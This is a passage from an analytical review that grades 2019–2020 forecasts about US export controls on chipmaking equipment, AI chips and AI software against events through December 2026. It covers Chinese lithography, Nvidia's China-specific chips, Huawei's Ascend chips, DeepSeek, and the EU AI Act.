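China began producing its own immersion lithography machines in 2026. The manufacturer is Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that planned to make about five machines in 2026 and twenty in 2027, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026). The first five had reached customers by the end of July, and chipmakers were testing them for 28-nanometre production, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026).

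The five machines under test are far from replacing ASML's. JP Morgan analysts pointed out that a chip factory needs machines that stay fast, accurate and reliable over thousands of wafers. Some of the hardest parts to make still come from abroad. Yuliangsheng, a start-up whose team Aishengna absorbed, built a machine around lenses that the German firm Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to a Financial Times investigation summarised in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026). Chinese firms also supply under 1 percent of the light-sensitive coating that immersion machines need, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

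Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), China's best-known lithography company, claims that more than 90 percent of the key components in its chip-printing machines are Chinese, according to DIGITIMES's *China's lithography ambitions gain ground as SMEE claims 90% local sourcing* (2026). This could be true even though another firm's machine depends on German lenses. But the share of Chinese components is a poor measure of independence, because a machine that lacks one lens cannot print anything.

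In June 2026 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would reach commercial-scale production of immersion machines in the mid-2030s and put ASML's share of the current market at 98.7 percent, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). Aishengna's deliveries a month later do not yet contradict that forecast, because it concerned commercial scale and Aishengna had made five machines. The article nevertheless treats the deliveries as an embarrassment for the forecast.

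Chinese EUV machines are further off. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had built a prototype EUV machine that was still years from production. The following October a Shanghai start-up, Langdao Silex, showed a prototype of only the light source. It produces 15 watts and needs three to five more years before mass production, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026). Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a commercially viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suspected that such announcements were partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions were pointless. Khan estimated in January 2021 that a commercial Chinese machine was at least a decade away, and nothing has yet contradicted that estimate.

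### Did the controls speed up Chinese toolmaking?

Critics of the controls say they backfired. They argue that Chinese chipmakers preferred foreign machines and would have kept buying them, but American pressure gave Chinese toolmakers customers and state money they would not otherwise have had. Defenders reply that China was set on replacing foreign equipment anyway, so the controls had little downside and at least made that harder.

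The timing of Chinese policy supports the defenders of the controls. An official roadmap from September 2015, three years before the first major chip sanctions, set targets for replacing foreign equipment, including Chinese immersion machines before 2025 and Chinese EUV machines before 2030. A 2006 plan had already called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors.

CSIS also compares chipmaking with solar manufacturing. The United States put no export controls on equipment for making solar cells, and China now dominates both the equipment and the cells. This shows that selling freely does not keep China dependent, but it is weaker evidence about chips, because solar equipment is much simpler to make.

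The critics have good evidence that American restrictions helped motivate China to build up its own chip industry. In April 2018 the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms firm ZTE from American chips, and Xi Jinping treated this as a turning point in his speeches at the time. Beijing then told local governments to do everything in their power to support the chip industry. In 2019 the memory-chip maker YMTC assigned more than 800 of its own and its suppliers' employees to work on removing American technology from its production. It did so because it feared American controls, although no significant ones applied to it at the time.

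So the controls made Chinese buyers more willing to use Chinese machines. CSIS uses research spending at the eight largest listed Chinese equipment firms to try to judge whether the controls also made those machines better or got them built sooner. Spending grew very fast from 2015 and kept growing after 2022, but at a slower rate. If the October 2022 rule had set off a boom, the rate should have risen. CSIS suggests the slowdown happened because the rule cut Chinese firms off from American parts and expertise, or because the rush to buy foreign machines temporarily reduced demand for Chinese ones.

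The eight firms exclude the companies that matter most to this dispute, SMEE and Huawei's equipment subsidiaries, because they don't publish the figures. The controls restricted lithography most tightly and hurt Huawei more than any other company. According to Stanciuc, Huawei has since invested in Chinese lithography suppliers and pushed SMIC to use their machines. It probably would not have done this if it could still buy its chips from TSMC. The critics therefore have a better case on lithography than the industry totals suggest.

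It is doubtful that the controls brought the Aishengna machine forward by much. The company seems to have taken over a project that was already under way, although the timing of its founding suggests a response to the American rule. The state founded it in August 2023, ten months after the rule, with capital of 7 billion yuan. It took in engineers from SMEE, and Khan reported in January 2021 that SMEE already planned to introduce a 28-nanometre immersion machine in the near future. Aishengna's first machines reached customers about a year and a half after the deadline in the 2015 roadmap. Official Chinese targets are often too ambitious, so the missed deadline doesn't prove that the controls caused a delay, but it does count against the claim that they sped up the work.

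The controls have probably both increased China's effort and reduced the foreign help available to it, with the two effects partly cancelling out so far. The balance could still shift, because engineers who spend years getting Chinese machines to work in real factories learn things that subsidies alone don't provide, and SMIC now has a strong reason to let them try.

Allen, who favours strong controls, argues that the real mistake was half measures, which he says gave China nearly the full incentive to replace foreign equipment and several years to stockpile it. The argument fits the record, but it resembles the excuse Tetlock's experts gave, that the conditions of their forecasts were never met. It would be more convincing if someone had predicted in 2020 what weaker controls would do.

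### Scores

Governments never refused licences across the board for 45 nanometres and below, so the two capacity figures remain untested. Chinese capacity for older chips expanded while sales continued, as Khan and Flynn would have expected. Their forecast of little long-term revenue loss also depended on such refusals, so it is untested too. Khan's narrower claim, that a 16-nanometre threshold would cost equipment firms little in the near term, came true.

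Khan's other claim about that threshold did worse. SMIC could still buy machines for its older factories and use them for advanced chips, but that does not excuse the claim, because Khan had considered such diversion. He judged the risk low because the machines fill rooms, break easily and usually need the maker's help to install. It was too early to grade the claim at the end of 2024, when the Dutch and Japanese rules were little more than a year old and Chinese factories had fresh stockpiles. By December 2026 SMIC had brought out N+3 and, at the government's direction, was licensing its two latest processes to a second chipmaker, Hua Hong. Neither fact measures wafer output, but both suggest that China has added advanced capacity.

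The premise that China could not replace foreign machines loses half a mark because of Aishengna. The 2 percent market share claim also loses half a mark because the share had reached 3.2 percent by 2023, though that is still small enough to support the argument.

| Claim or advice | Part | End of 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three countries hold over 90 percent of the equipment market | Premise | Held | Held |
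| China makes about 2 percent of equipment | Premise | Partly held | Partly held |
| China cannot replace the foreign machines it needs | Premise | Held | Partly held |
| Denial at 45 nm cuts China's capacity share from 15.2 to 10.6 percent | Prediction | Untested | Untested |
| Denial at 45 nm cuts its quality-adjusted share from 3 to 0.2 percent | Prediction | Untested | Untested |
| Denial at 45 nm costs equipment firms little or no long-term revenue | Prediction | Untested | Untested |
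| Without EUV, China does not get beyond 7 nm | Prediction | Borne out | Borne out |
| Controls at 16 nm cost equipment firms little in the near term (Khan) | Prediction | Borne out | Borne out |
| Controls at 16 nm stop China from adding advanced capacity (Khan) | Prediction | Untested | Contradicted |
| No commercial Chinese EUV machine for at least a decade (Khan) | Prediction | Untested | Untested |
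| Keep EUV machines out of China | Uptake | Adopted | Adopted |
| Presume denial for equipment at 45 nm and below | Uptake | Partly adopted | Partly adopted |
| Control equipment exports, alone and with allies (the commission, 2021) | Uptake | Adopted | Adopted |

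## Hold back from controlling AI chips (2020)

In February 2020, Flynn advised the US government not to put broad controls on AI chips until it had strong controls on the machines that make them. Two months later, he and Khan gave the same advice, and recommended denying chips only to the Chinese military and surveillance agencies.

This recommendation mostly meant leaving existing rules in place. *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China* (Khan, 2020) explains that the US list of controlled goods did not cover graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of processor Nvidia sells for AI. Exporters needed licences for some other chips, and officials usually granted them. Only certain buyers, such as Huawei and several supercomputing centres, faced stricter rules.

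### Why the order mattered

Flynn's argument, expanded here from a few sentences, starts with a Chinese company that can buy Nvidia's chips and so has little reason to buy worse ones from a Chinese designer. If the United States bans the sale, the company buys from the Chinese designer instead, and the Chinese government adds subsidies. The designer then needs a factory to make its chips. If Chinese factories can still import American, Dutch and Japanese machines, they expand to meet the new demand, and after some years China no longer needs the foreign chips.

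If the equipment controls come first, the Chinese designer gains customers but can't find a factory to make its chips. China has to keep importing chips, so the exporting countries keep their leverage.

The two papers differ on when a government can safely restrict chips. Flynn asked for stricter enforcement and for equipment controls to come first. In an endnote, Khan and Flynn suggested waiting until those controls had limited China's chipmaking capacity. That could take many years, because they expected the machines already in China to wear out gradually.

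### The TaihuLight supercomputer

Flynn cited only one case as evidence that China would replace banned chips. By his account, export controls in 2016 stopped Intel from shipping Xeon processors for the Sunway TaihuLight, a supercomputer in Wuxi. China used its own SW26010 processor instead, and less than a year and a half later TaihuLight was the fastest computer in the world. Flynn added that the Chinese chip industry gained experience and hundreds of millions of dollars that Intel would have earned. Khan repeated the story in October 2020 and wrote that the ban had "backfired".

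The restriction was real, but it began earlier and applied to a different computer. Intel told The Register (2015) that the Commerce Department had told it the previous August that it needed a licence to ship Xeon chips for certain projects with Inspur, a Chinese customer. Intel applied for the licence, and the department refused it.

In February 2015 BIS also added four Chinese institutions to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods. They were a military university and the computing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) concerned the supercomputers Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, which US officials believed were helping China's nuclear weapons work. BIS did not add the Wuxi centre until April 2021, in its *Addition of Entities to the Entity List*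 (2021).

Feldman (2016), in *China Tops Supercomputer Rankings with New 93-Petaflop Machine*, wrote that the embargo probably did not affect TaihuLight's timetable, because the machine was going to use Chinese processors anyway. Its builders had already used an older chip from the same family, ShenWei, in a 2011 machine.

The processors alone are also unlikely to have brought in hundreds of millions of dollars, because the whole machine cost about $270 million including research, according to The Next Platform's *A Look Inside China's Chart-Topping New Supercomputer*. Flynn's source for the lost income was an April 2015 article. Fox Business' *The U.S. Government Crushes Intel Corporation's Chinese Supercomputer Chip Sales*, which has the same title, is about Tianhe-2, so he seems to have confused the two computers.

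Tianhe-2 would have been a better example. Its owners planned to upgrade it with new Intel chips to more than 100 petaflops (a petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). Feldman thought they would have managed this well before TaihuLight appeared in June 2016, but the ban made them wait. Feldman's *Tianhe-2 Supercomputer Being Upgraded to 95 Petaflops* (2017) reported that a Chinese processor, the Matrix-2000, would replace the Intel ones. The ban therefore seems to have delayed China by a year or two, after which it had a machine nearly as fast as planned with fewer American parts. Even in this case, the ban may not have caused the switch to Chinese processors. The Next Platform's *China Intercepts U.S. Restrictions with Homegrown Supercomputer Chips* argued that the Chinese processor must already have been in development.

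Even a sound supercomputer example could not have supported the argument, because a government can build a supercomputer and still fail to build a commercial AI chip industry. TaihuLight needed 40,960 processors, the state paid for them, and scientists adapted their programs to that one machine. A commercial industry has to make hundreds of thousands of AI chips a year at a price companies will pay, with software that lets those companies move their work over easily.

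A case that fits Flynn's argument much better came a few months after his brief. BIS had put Huawei on the Entity List in 2019, and in 2020 it also barred factories anywhere in the world from using American equipment to make Huawei's chips. Khan thought Huawei might run out of chips, but it turned to SMIC for its 7-nanometre phone processors.

Flynn had warned about this sequence, in which the United States blocks chip sales while still allowing sales of chipmaking equipment, and China makes replacement chips. However, the cause here was a control on one buyer, and Flynn had thought such carefully targeted controls might be appropriate. He expected broad controls to create demand for Chinese chips, but a customer as large as Huawei could create a lot of that demand alone.

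### Four forecasting scenarios

CSET also used the argument in Foretell, a pilot project that crowdsourced forecasts of policy-relevant events. CSET described four possible futures, based on whether China could import foreign chips and whether it could import foreign equipment, and chose seven measures to track which one was approaching.

| | Chips on sale | Chips controlled |
|---|---|---|
| **Equipment on sale** | I. China imports chips while building its own industry, and the United States slowly loses leverage | III. China subsidises its chipmakers and greatly expands output, much of it older chips; US chip firms lose revenue and equipment firms flourish |
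| **Equipment controlled** | II. China stays dependent on imported chips; equipment firms lose some revenue, then recover | IV. China struggles to make anything but older chips; the industry splits in two, and US and allied firms suffer lasting harm |

Flynn wanted scenario II and feared scenario III. Since October 2022, US policy has restricted both chips and the equipment to make them, as in scenario IV. The results have been a mixture of III and IV. China struggled to make advanced chips in quantity. But the equipment controls were partial, so Chinese factories expanded their output of older chips, and equipment firms made record sales to them through 2024, as in scenario III.

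The lasting harm to American firms did not happen. Nvidia's sales have grown several times over since 2022, because demand for AI chips after ChatGPT far outweighed the sales it lost in China. In the scenarios, China's market was very hard to replace, which was a reasonable assumption before that boom.

### The chip rules from 2022 to 2026

The rule that BIS issued on 7 October 2022 restricted chips and equipment together, so it followed neither Flynn's order nor the reverse.

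The chip half required a licence only for processors that reached limits on both calculating speed and the speed of exchanging data with other chips. BIS measured calculating speed by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip performs each second by the length, in bits, of the numbers it handles, and set the limit at 4,800. Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 989 × 16, or about 15,800. The limit for exchanging data was 600 gigabytes a second. To stay under it, Nvidia slowed the H100's connections to 400 gigabytes a second and sold the result in China as the H800. For AI work, the H800 calculated as fast as the H100.

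BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023. It dropped the connection-speed test and added a limit on computing speed per unit of chip area, to stop buyers from combining many small chips instead. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores about 2,400, or 15 percent of the H100's score. The H20 has more memory than the H100, which makes it useful for running trained models. In December 2024 BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, along with more kinds of equipment.

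Policy then changed direction several times. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted every country into tiers for chip licences and also covered some model weights. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's briefing *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

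In April 2025 the Trump administration had also stopped sales of the H20 to China by requiring licences. It reversed this in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with the government taking 25 percent, and BIS changed its licensing policy to match in January 2026. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and more than six times as fast as the H20.

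The November 2026 rule tightened the controls again. It concerns remote access, in which a company uses chips over the internet without owning them. A seller anywhere in the world now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is a total score of 12 million, which equals about 760 H100s. Linked data centres count as one, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting a customer's work among them. Those already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

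The rule also requires licences for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sees a risk that they will end up in China. It formally withdraws most of the Diffusion Rule. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the new rule as a way to stop companies from evading existing limits through data centres in third countries.

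### How Chinese firms got computing power anyway

Most of the chips Chinese firms imported were legal. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, estimated in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025) that China bought about a million of Nvidia's weakened chips in 2024.

Others came illegally. Huawei worked with a shell company that obtained more than 2 million chips from TSMC before the scheme ended in 2024. Smugglers also brought finished Nvidia chips into China. Most of the smuggling cases journalists uncovered were small, but Miller argued that there were so many that the total must be significant. By early 2023, Chinese military institutions had bought H100s in small batches from sellers inside China, according to CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger*. This is a problem for Khan and Flynn's plan, which required exporters to supply Chinese businesses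 while keeping the same chips from the military.

Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad, because until November 2026 the rules focused on where chips went rather than who used them. A Chinese firm could, for example, pay for time on Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre without importing anything. BIS now says its older rules already restricted some of these arrangements, a claim Morrison Foerster calls contestable.

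The 2020 briefs barely considered renting chips. Khan and Flynn's joint brief does not mention it. Flynn's own brief mentions it once, in an endnote that uses Google's sale of access to its AI chips to illustrate why companies give software away. Khan's October survey mentions the cloud only as a way to deliver chip-design software. The Foretell scenarios measured China's access to foreign chips by its imports, American exports and policy changes, none of which would capture a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia.

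This omission affects the argument about order. Flynn and Khan assumed that a Chinese company cut off from foreign chips would have to buy Chinese ones. But companies could also rent or smuggle foreign chips, so the gaps in the controls probably slowed the substitution that Flynn had predicted. If so, closing the gaps should speed it up.

The first reports after the November rule point that way, although they come mostly from companies with a reason to sound confident. According to Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls*, the Shanghai designer Biren said it had replaced the foreign parts and services it needed with domestic or in-house ones. Its shares still fell to their lowest level since it listed, and industry insiders warned that the rule could disrupt supply in the short term.

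### What Huawei could make

Huawei designs the Ascend series, China's leading AI chips. The Commerce Department told Congress in 2025 that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips that year, a fifth as many as the weakened Nvidia chips China had imported in 2024. Miller concluded that the shell company was Huawei's largest supplier.

By September 2026 Huawei had brought forward the training version of its next chip, the Ascend 960, by three quarters, and had admitted that supply could not keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). The Ascend 960 goes on sale in 2027, and Huawei's chips still trail Nvidia's best (The Straits Times, 2026, *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*). In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimated that Huawei would produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia (the number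 of chips times the speed of each). They expected Huawei to improve a great deal by 2030 without catching up, mainly because export controls limit its expansion.

Huawei's position inside China looks much stronger. Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, reported that the two companies were set to dominate sales of AI server chips as Nvidia retreated. Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* reports that analysts forecast Chinese chips will almost completely replace foreign ones.

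But market share is a misleading measure here. If China buys a million foreign chips and 200,000 Chinese ones, the Chinese share is 17 percent. If the foreign chips then stop coming, the Chinese share rises to 100 percent even if China makes no more chips than before, and the country has a sixth of the chips it had. China has replaced imports in Flynn's sense only if Chinese chips do the work that the imported ones did, and Huawei's supply problems suggest that they don't yet.

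### What DeepSeek showed

Many people took DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, as proof that the chip controls had failed. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 H800s for about 2.8 million chip-hours, which comes to $5.6 million at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. That figure covers only the final training run, not the earlier experiments, the staff or the cost of buying the chips.

The H800 was legal to sell in China until October 2023, so DeepSeek's success shows that BIS set its first limits badly. Those limits slowed the connections between chips, and DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that made up for much of the loss. DeepSeek's success gives little support to Flynn's warning, because the chips were American. If anything, DeepSeek in 2024 was the kind of company that Khan and Flynn had hoped for, a successful Chinese business that depended on imported hardware.

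The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, complained about that dependence in 2024, saying that money had never been the obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it had to limit access to its service, presumably because it had too few chips. An executive at Tencent's cloud business also warned that the shortage could slow AI adoption.

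China may have had too few good chips in well-run data centres and too many weak ones elsewhere. According to media reports that Miller cites, up to 80 percent of the country's AI chips may have been idle in 2025. State-owned firms had built many data centres that ran too unreliably to serve large models.

### Miller's assessment and the case against it

Miller found that the controls had greatly slowed Chinese chipmaking and kept Huawei almost entirely out of foreign data centres, but had not seriously slowed China's progress on AI models. He credited much of the effect to the controls on chipmaking equipment. Because SMIC could not make Ascend chips in large numbers, Chinese firms still wanted American ones.

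That is the mechanism Flynn described, and it is the best evidence in his favour, but it rests partly on a guess about what would have happened without the equipment controls. Miller thinks that with ASML's EUV machines SMIC would probably have become the world's second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. CSET's own scenarios gave Chinese firms only a small chance of building the most advanced factories, even if they could import any equipment they wanted. If CSET was right, the controls achieved less than Miller believes.

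Critics of the chip controls mostly worry about their long-term effects. *Balancing the Ledger*, written soon after the October 2023 rule, warned that American firms would lose Chinese revenue and have less to spend on research. It said the idea that controls could significantly slow China was only a hypothesis. The worry about revenue has not come true for Nvidia. There is more support for the worry that Chinese chips will replace American ones, since Chinese designers now have a large home market with few foreign rivals.

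RealClearMarkets' *Better for China To Be Reliant On Us Than Self-Sufficient* (2025) called for selective licences instead of a ban, so that China would keep relying on American technology. This is close to Khan and Flynn's position on chips. It was partly tested in July 2025, when the United States allowed sales of the H20 chip again. Chinese regulators urged companies not to buy it because Beijing preferred some shortage of chips to becoming more dependent on the United States.

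In Khan and Flynn's defense, this may have happened partly because three years of controls had taught Beijing to distrust American suppliers. But Beijing wanted self-sufficiency before the chip controls. It set up its national chip fund in 2014, as CSIS notes, six years before Khan and Flynn recommended keeping China dependent. Continued sales might have slowed the effort, but they probably wouldn't have stopped it.

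### Scores

Flynn's main prediction applied to broad chip controls imposed without strong equipment controls already in place. This happened in October 2022, when BIS imposed both on the same day, and the equipment controls were too narrow to stop Chinese factories from expanding.

He predicted that China would respond to controls by investing more in chipmaking, replacing imported chips and eroding the foreign lead. China did invest more, but its spending was already rising, so the controls explain only part of the increase. At the end of 2024 it was too early to say whether China would replace the imports. By December 2026 Chinese chip designers were taking over their home market but could not meet its demand.

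Khan and Flynn predicted that continued chip sales would preserve China's dependence. This remains untested, because sales never continued freely while strict equipment controls were in place. The H20 episode is evidence against the prediction, but it isn't conclusive.

| Claim or advice | Part | End of 2024 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A ban on Intel chips led China to build TaihuLight with its own | Premise | Failed | Failed |
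| Exporters can supply Chinese businesses and keep chips from the military | Premise | Partly held | Partly held |
| Broad chip controls without earlier equipment controls make China invest more in chipmaking | Prediction | Borne out | Borne out |
| Such controls lead China to replace imported chips and erode the foreign lead | Prediction | Untested | Partly borne out |
| Commercial sales, with equipment controlled, keep China dependent | Prediction | Untested | Untested |
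| With both controlled, China makes little beyond older chips (Foretell) | Prediction | Partly borne out | Partly borne out |
| With both controlled, US and allied firms suffer lasting harm (Foretell) | Prediction | Contradicted | Contradicted |
| No broad chip controls until equipment controls are in place | Uptake | Partly adopted | Partly adopted |
| Keep selling chips for peaceful commercial use | Uptake | Partly adopted | Partly adopted |

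## Leave general-purpose AI software uncontrolled (2019 and 2020)

In August 2018 Congress passed a law requiring officials to identify the "emerging and foundational" technologies essential to US national security and put them under export control. On 19 November the Bureau of Industry and Security asked the public which new technologies it should control. Its *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018) listed fourteen fields, including AI, robotics and hypersonic flight. The eleven examples under AI included neural networks, computer vision, machine translation, speech recognition, and programs that schedule work or play games.

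The list, read literally, covered nearly everything people called AI in 2018. Any control under the law had to require at least a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo, and the United States has had an arms embargo on China since 1989. The controls could also apply inside the United States, because the "deemed export" rule treats showing controlled technical information to a Chinese colleague in California as exporting it to China.

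BIS was asking for criteria and had not proposed any of this. It wrote that it did not seek power over "fundamental research", the kind that scientists publish. But the list alarmed companies and universities. Fischer and colleagues count 245 comments, including ones from Google, Facebook and OpenAI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Trade Controls*, a report from the University of Maryland and the Strategic Trade Research Institute, Viski, Jones and colleagues (2020) write that over 85 percent of the responses concerned AI.

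### CSET's case against software controls

In one of those comments, a letter of January 2019, Matheny argued that software controls would do harm and would also fail. They would cut the profits that pay for research, burden small firms most, and make American laboratories less attractive to foreign researchers. They would fail because software is easy to steal and AI is hard to define. Matheny thought it impractical to list all the algorithms, models, "parameter weights" and datasets. Under a vague rule, careful researchers would share too little and reckless ones would use the vagueness to avoid complying.

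The letter allowed narrow exceptions for products built for police and intelligence agencies, components of censorship tools, and biometric technology that governments can use for mass surveillance.

A year later Flynn gave the argument more structure. By "general-purpose AI software" he meant the free libraries that programmers use to build AI systems, such as Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch, not general-purpose models like GPT-3, which did not exist yet. He compared a library to a machinist's shop. A programmer brings in a large set of examples and leaves with a specialised tool that "can only serve a single, narrow purpose".

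Flynn also argued that a company that gives away a library has no reason to help a government keep it from foreigners. The company wants the library to spread, because outside programmers improve it for free, new employees arrive already trained on it, and the company can sell other products that work with it. A company that sells a finished tool wants to guard it. Flynn's example was Palantir, which charged many thousands of dollars per user for its data software.

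He advised the government to leave general-purpose AI software uncontrolled and watch specialized tools, which he thought existing rules already covered. The Commerce Department's control list included software specially designed for controlled goods, and equipment for crime control and surveillance.

Flynn's warnings about the harm of controlling general-purpose AI software were partly misdirected. He wrote that it would be as if the rest of the world had Wikipedia while American researchers mailed encyclopedias to one another. But BIS had said it was not interested in controlling fundamental research, and US rules already exempted most published software. He and Matheny made a stronger argument, that company researchers also shared code and data that did not meet the legal definition of fundamental research. Controls could have restricted that sharing.

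Both also warned that controls would damage the government's already poor relations with AI companies. Google had recently withdrawn from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, after its employees protested.

### The satellite-image rule

BIS did control one kind of AI software, about six weeks before Flynn's brief came out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) required a licence for exports to every country except Canada. It applied to software for training a neural network to analyse satellite images and similar data, but only if the software did all of four things:

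1. It let the user mark objects, such as houses or vehicles, through a graphical interface.
2. It adjusted the marked samples to a common scale, colour and rotation.
3. It trained the network on those samples.
4. It used the trained network to find the objects in other images by matching their rotation.

BIS put the software in a temporary category for items that need control but are not on the ordinary list. That counts somewhat against Flynn's claim that existing rules already covered specialised tools. He had also said that "natural extensions" of those rules would cover future needs. This rule was arguably such an extension, but he does not mention the rule in his brief.

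Within weeks, Aitel, who ran a computer security company, attacked the rule in *We Need a Drastic Rethink on Export Controls for AI*. Aitel pointed out that the rule contained no numbers. An exporter can tell whether a chip is a 7-nanometre or a 15-nanometre one, but has no such test for this software. Aitel also thought that only the fourth condition was distinctive, since most machine learning projects that look for objects in images have an interface, clean up their data and train a network. The same code might work on medical scans or video game graphics without falling under the rule. Aitel argued that the more widely useful a technology is, the less a government achieves by controlling one use of it.

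Companies made similar complaints. Uber told BIS that the rule's ambiguous terms could lead to unintended control of other software.

Viski and colleagues saw the rule as a sign of a deeper change in method. Export control experts used to start with a weapon and work backwards to the goods needed to make it, but with AI, officials were starting with the technology and looking for the danger. They concluded that putting AI on control lists would probably be ineffective in most situations. They preferred investment screening, better tracking of technologies, and licence requirements triggered by a suspicious buyer or use.

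There was also a precedent. In 2013 Britain and France persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that agree on common control lists, to cover "intrusion software", or hacking tools. When the US government tried to implement the control, industry objected so strongly that officials withdrew it. They went back to the group and in 2017 obtained a narrower version with many more exemptions.

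This is useful support for CSET, but not all of it is independent. Viski and colleagues cite only Flynn for the claim that controls on general-purpose AI software would fail and might hurt American competitiveness.

In *Export Controls* (2020), the economist Chad Bown of the Peterson Institute warned from a trade policy perspective that broad controls could push companies to move their research abroad, and that uncertainty about future rules might make them postpone investment even if the rules never came. He also stressed that controls work only if other governments also restrict comparable technology.

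### Why broad controls did not follow

The satellite-image control was meant to become international. Wassenaar did not formally meet in 2020 because of the pandemic, and its limited meetings in 2021 left too little time to discuss the proposal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022) extended the American rule for a second time, to 6 January 2023. Any further extension needed a formal finding by a senior official.

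The published table of temporary controls does not make clear whether the rule stayed in force after that date. A June 2026 copy on CustomsMobile still lists the software, but it also lists an epoxy coating with an expiry date of November 2016, so a listing is weak evidence that a control is still in force.

BIS added other emerging technologies to its lists in 2020, including chemical weapons ingredients and software for designing the masks used in EUV lithography. By the end of 2024 it still had no general control on AI software. In May 2024 a House committee approved the ENFORCE Act, which would have given BIS clearer power over AI models, but the bill did not become law.

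CSET probably deserves only a little credit for this restraint. Fischer and colleagues report that by February 2019 Lynne Parker, a White House technology official, was already saying that the final list would be much shorter than the one in the call for comments. By then BIS had heard from many of the country's largest technology firms, which wanted the same thing as CSET and had more influence. Bown notes that a year later President Trump publicly told his administration to make it easy for foreigners to buy American products, although he was talking about jet engines and chips.

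### One model, many tasks

The premise that each trained system does one thing was already weak when Flynn wrote it down, and a paper he cited contained evidence against it. His brief mentions that an AI non-profit had refused to release one of its trained models the year before, as an example of how strongly researchers felt about openness. The model was OpenAI's GPT-2, and the paper he cited was *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. It reports that GPT-2, though trained only to predict the next word, could also translate, summarise and answer questions. GPT-2 did these things badly, so a reader in early 2020 could reasonably have treated these abilities as a curiosity.

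Others made the same assumption. Viski and colleagues limited their account of the risks to "narrow" AI and called the general kind futuristic.

A few months after Flynn's brief, GPT-3 did many of GPT-2's tasks well enough for OpenAI to sell access to it over the internet while keeping the weights to itself. Viski and colleagues had noticed companies starting to sell AI "as a service" and expected a market worth billions of dollars, but they had in mind many separate tools.

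GPT-3 was general but guarded, so it did not fit Flynn's division of software into two kinds, general and open or narrow and guarded.

| Type of software | Does the owner want it to spread freely? | Can a rule identify it by its use? |
|---|---|---|
| Library, such as PyTorch | Yes | No |
| Narrow trained system | No | Yes |
| General-purpose model with private weights | No | No |

Flynn's advice about libraries still holds. He argued that their owners give them away and that copies are everywhere, and both are still true. Even if the United States had somehow stopped Chinese programmers from using PyTorch, they could have switched to Baidu's library, PaddlePaddle, published in 2016, or Huawei's MindSpore, published in March 2020.

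But Flynn's argument gives little guidance on private general-purpose models. These are easier to control than a software library, because their owners already guard them and have a commercial reason to keep doing so. However, existing rules don't cover them as easily, because nobody designed them specially for a controlled weapon or a surveillance system. A government reading Flynn's brief in 2023 could have concluded either that such models were too general to control or that they were guarded products suitable for control. Matheny did take a position in his letter, where he listed weights among the things that are impractical to control.

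### The same premise in the European Union

Fourteen months after Flynn's brief, the European Commission made a similar mistake in a different area of law. Its proposed AI Act, published on 21 April 2021, would regulate AI systems sold in Europe by use. It would ban a few uses, set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones such as screening job applicants or assessing credit, and leave most others alone. The requirements would depend on a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use its provider had in mind.

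That works for a program that ranks job applicants. Its developer knows it is for hiring, can test it for bias against women, and can document the data. But if a recruitment agency builds the same service on a general-purpose model whose developer never intended it for hiring, the duties under the proposal could fall mainly on the agency, which has never seen the training data and can't retrain the model. The Commission had less excuse than Flynn, because GPT-3 had been on sale for almost a year.

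The EU's governments first tried to exclude general-purpose AI, in a compromise text from November 2021 that said a system would not fall under the law merely because it was general-purpose. After ChatGPT's release, however, the European Parliament voted in June 2023 to impose duties on the developers of what it called foundation models. France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules that autumn, preferring codes of conduct, and the negotiators reached a deal only in December.

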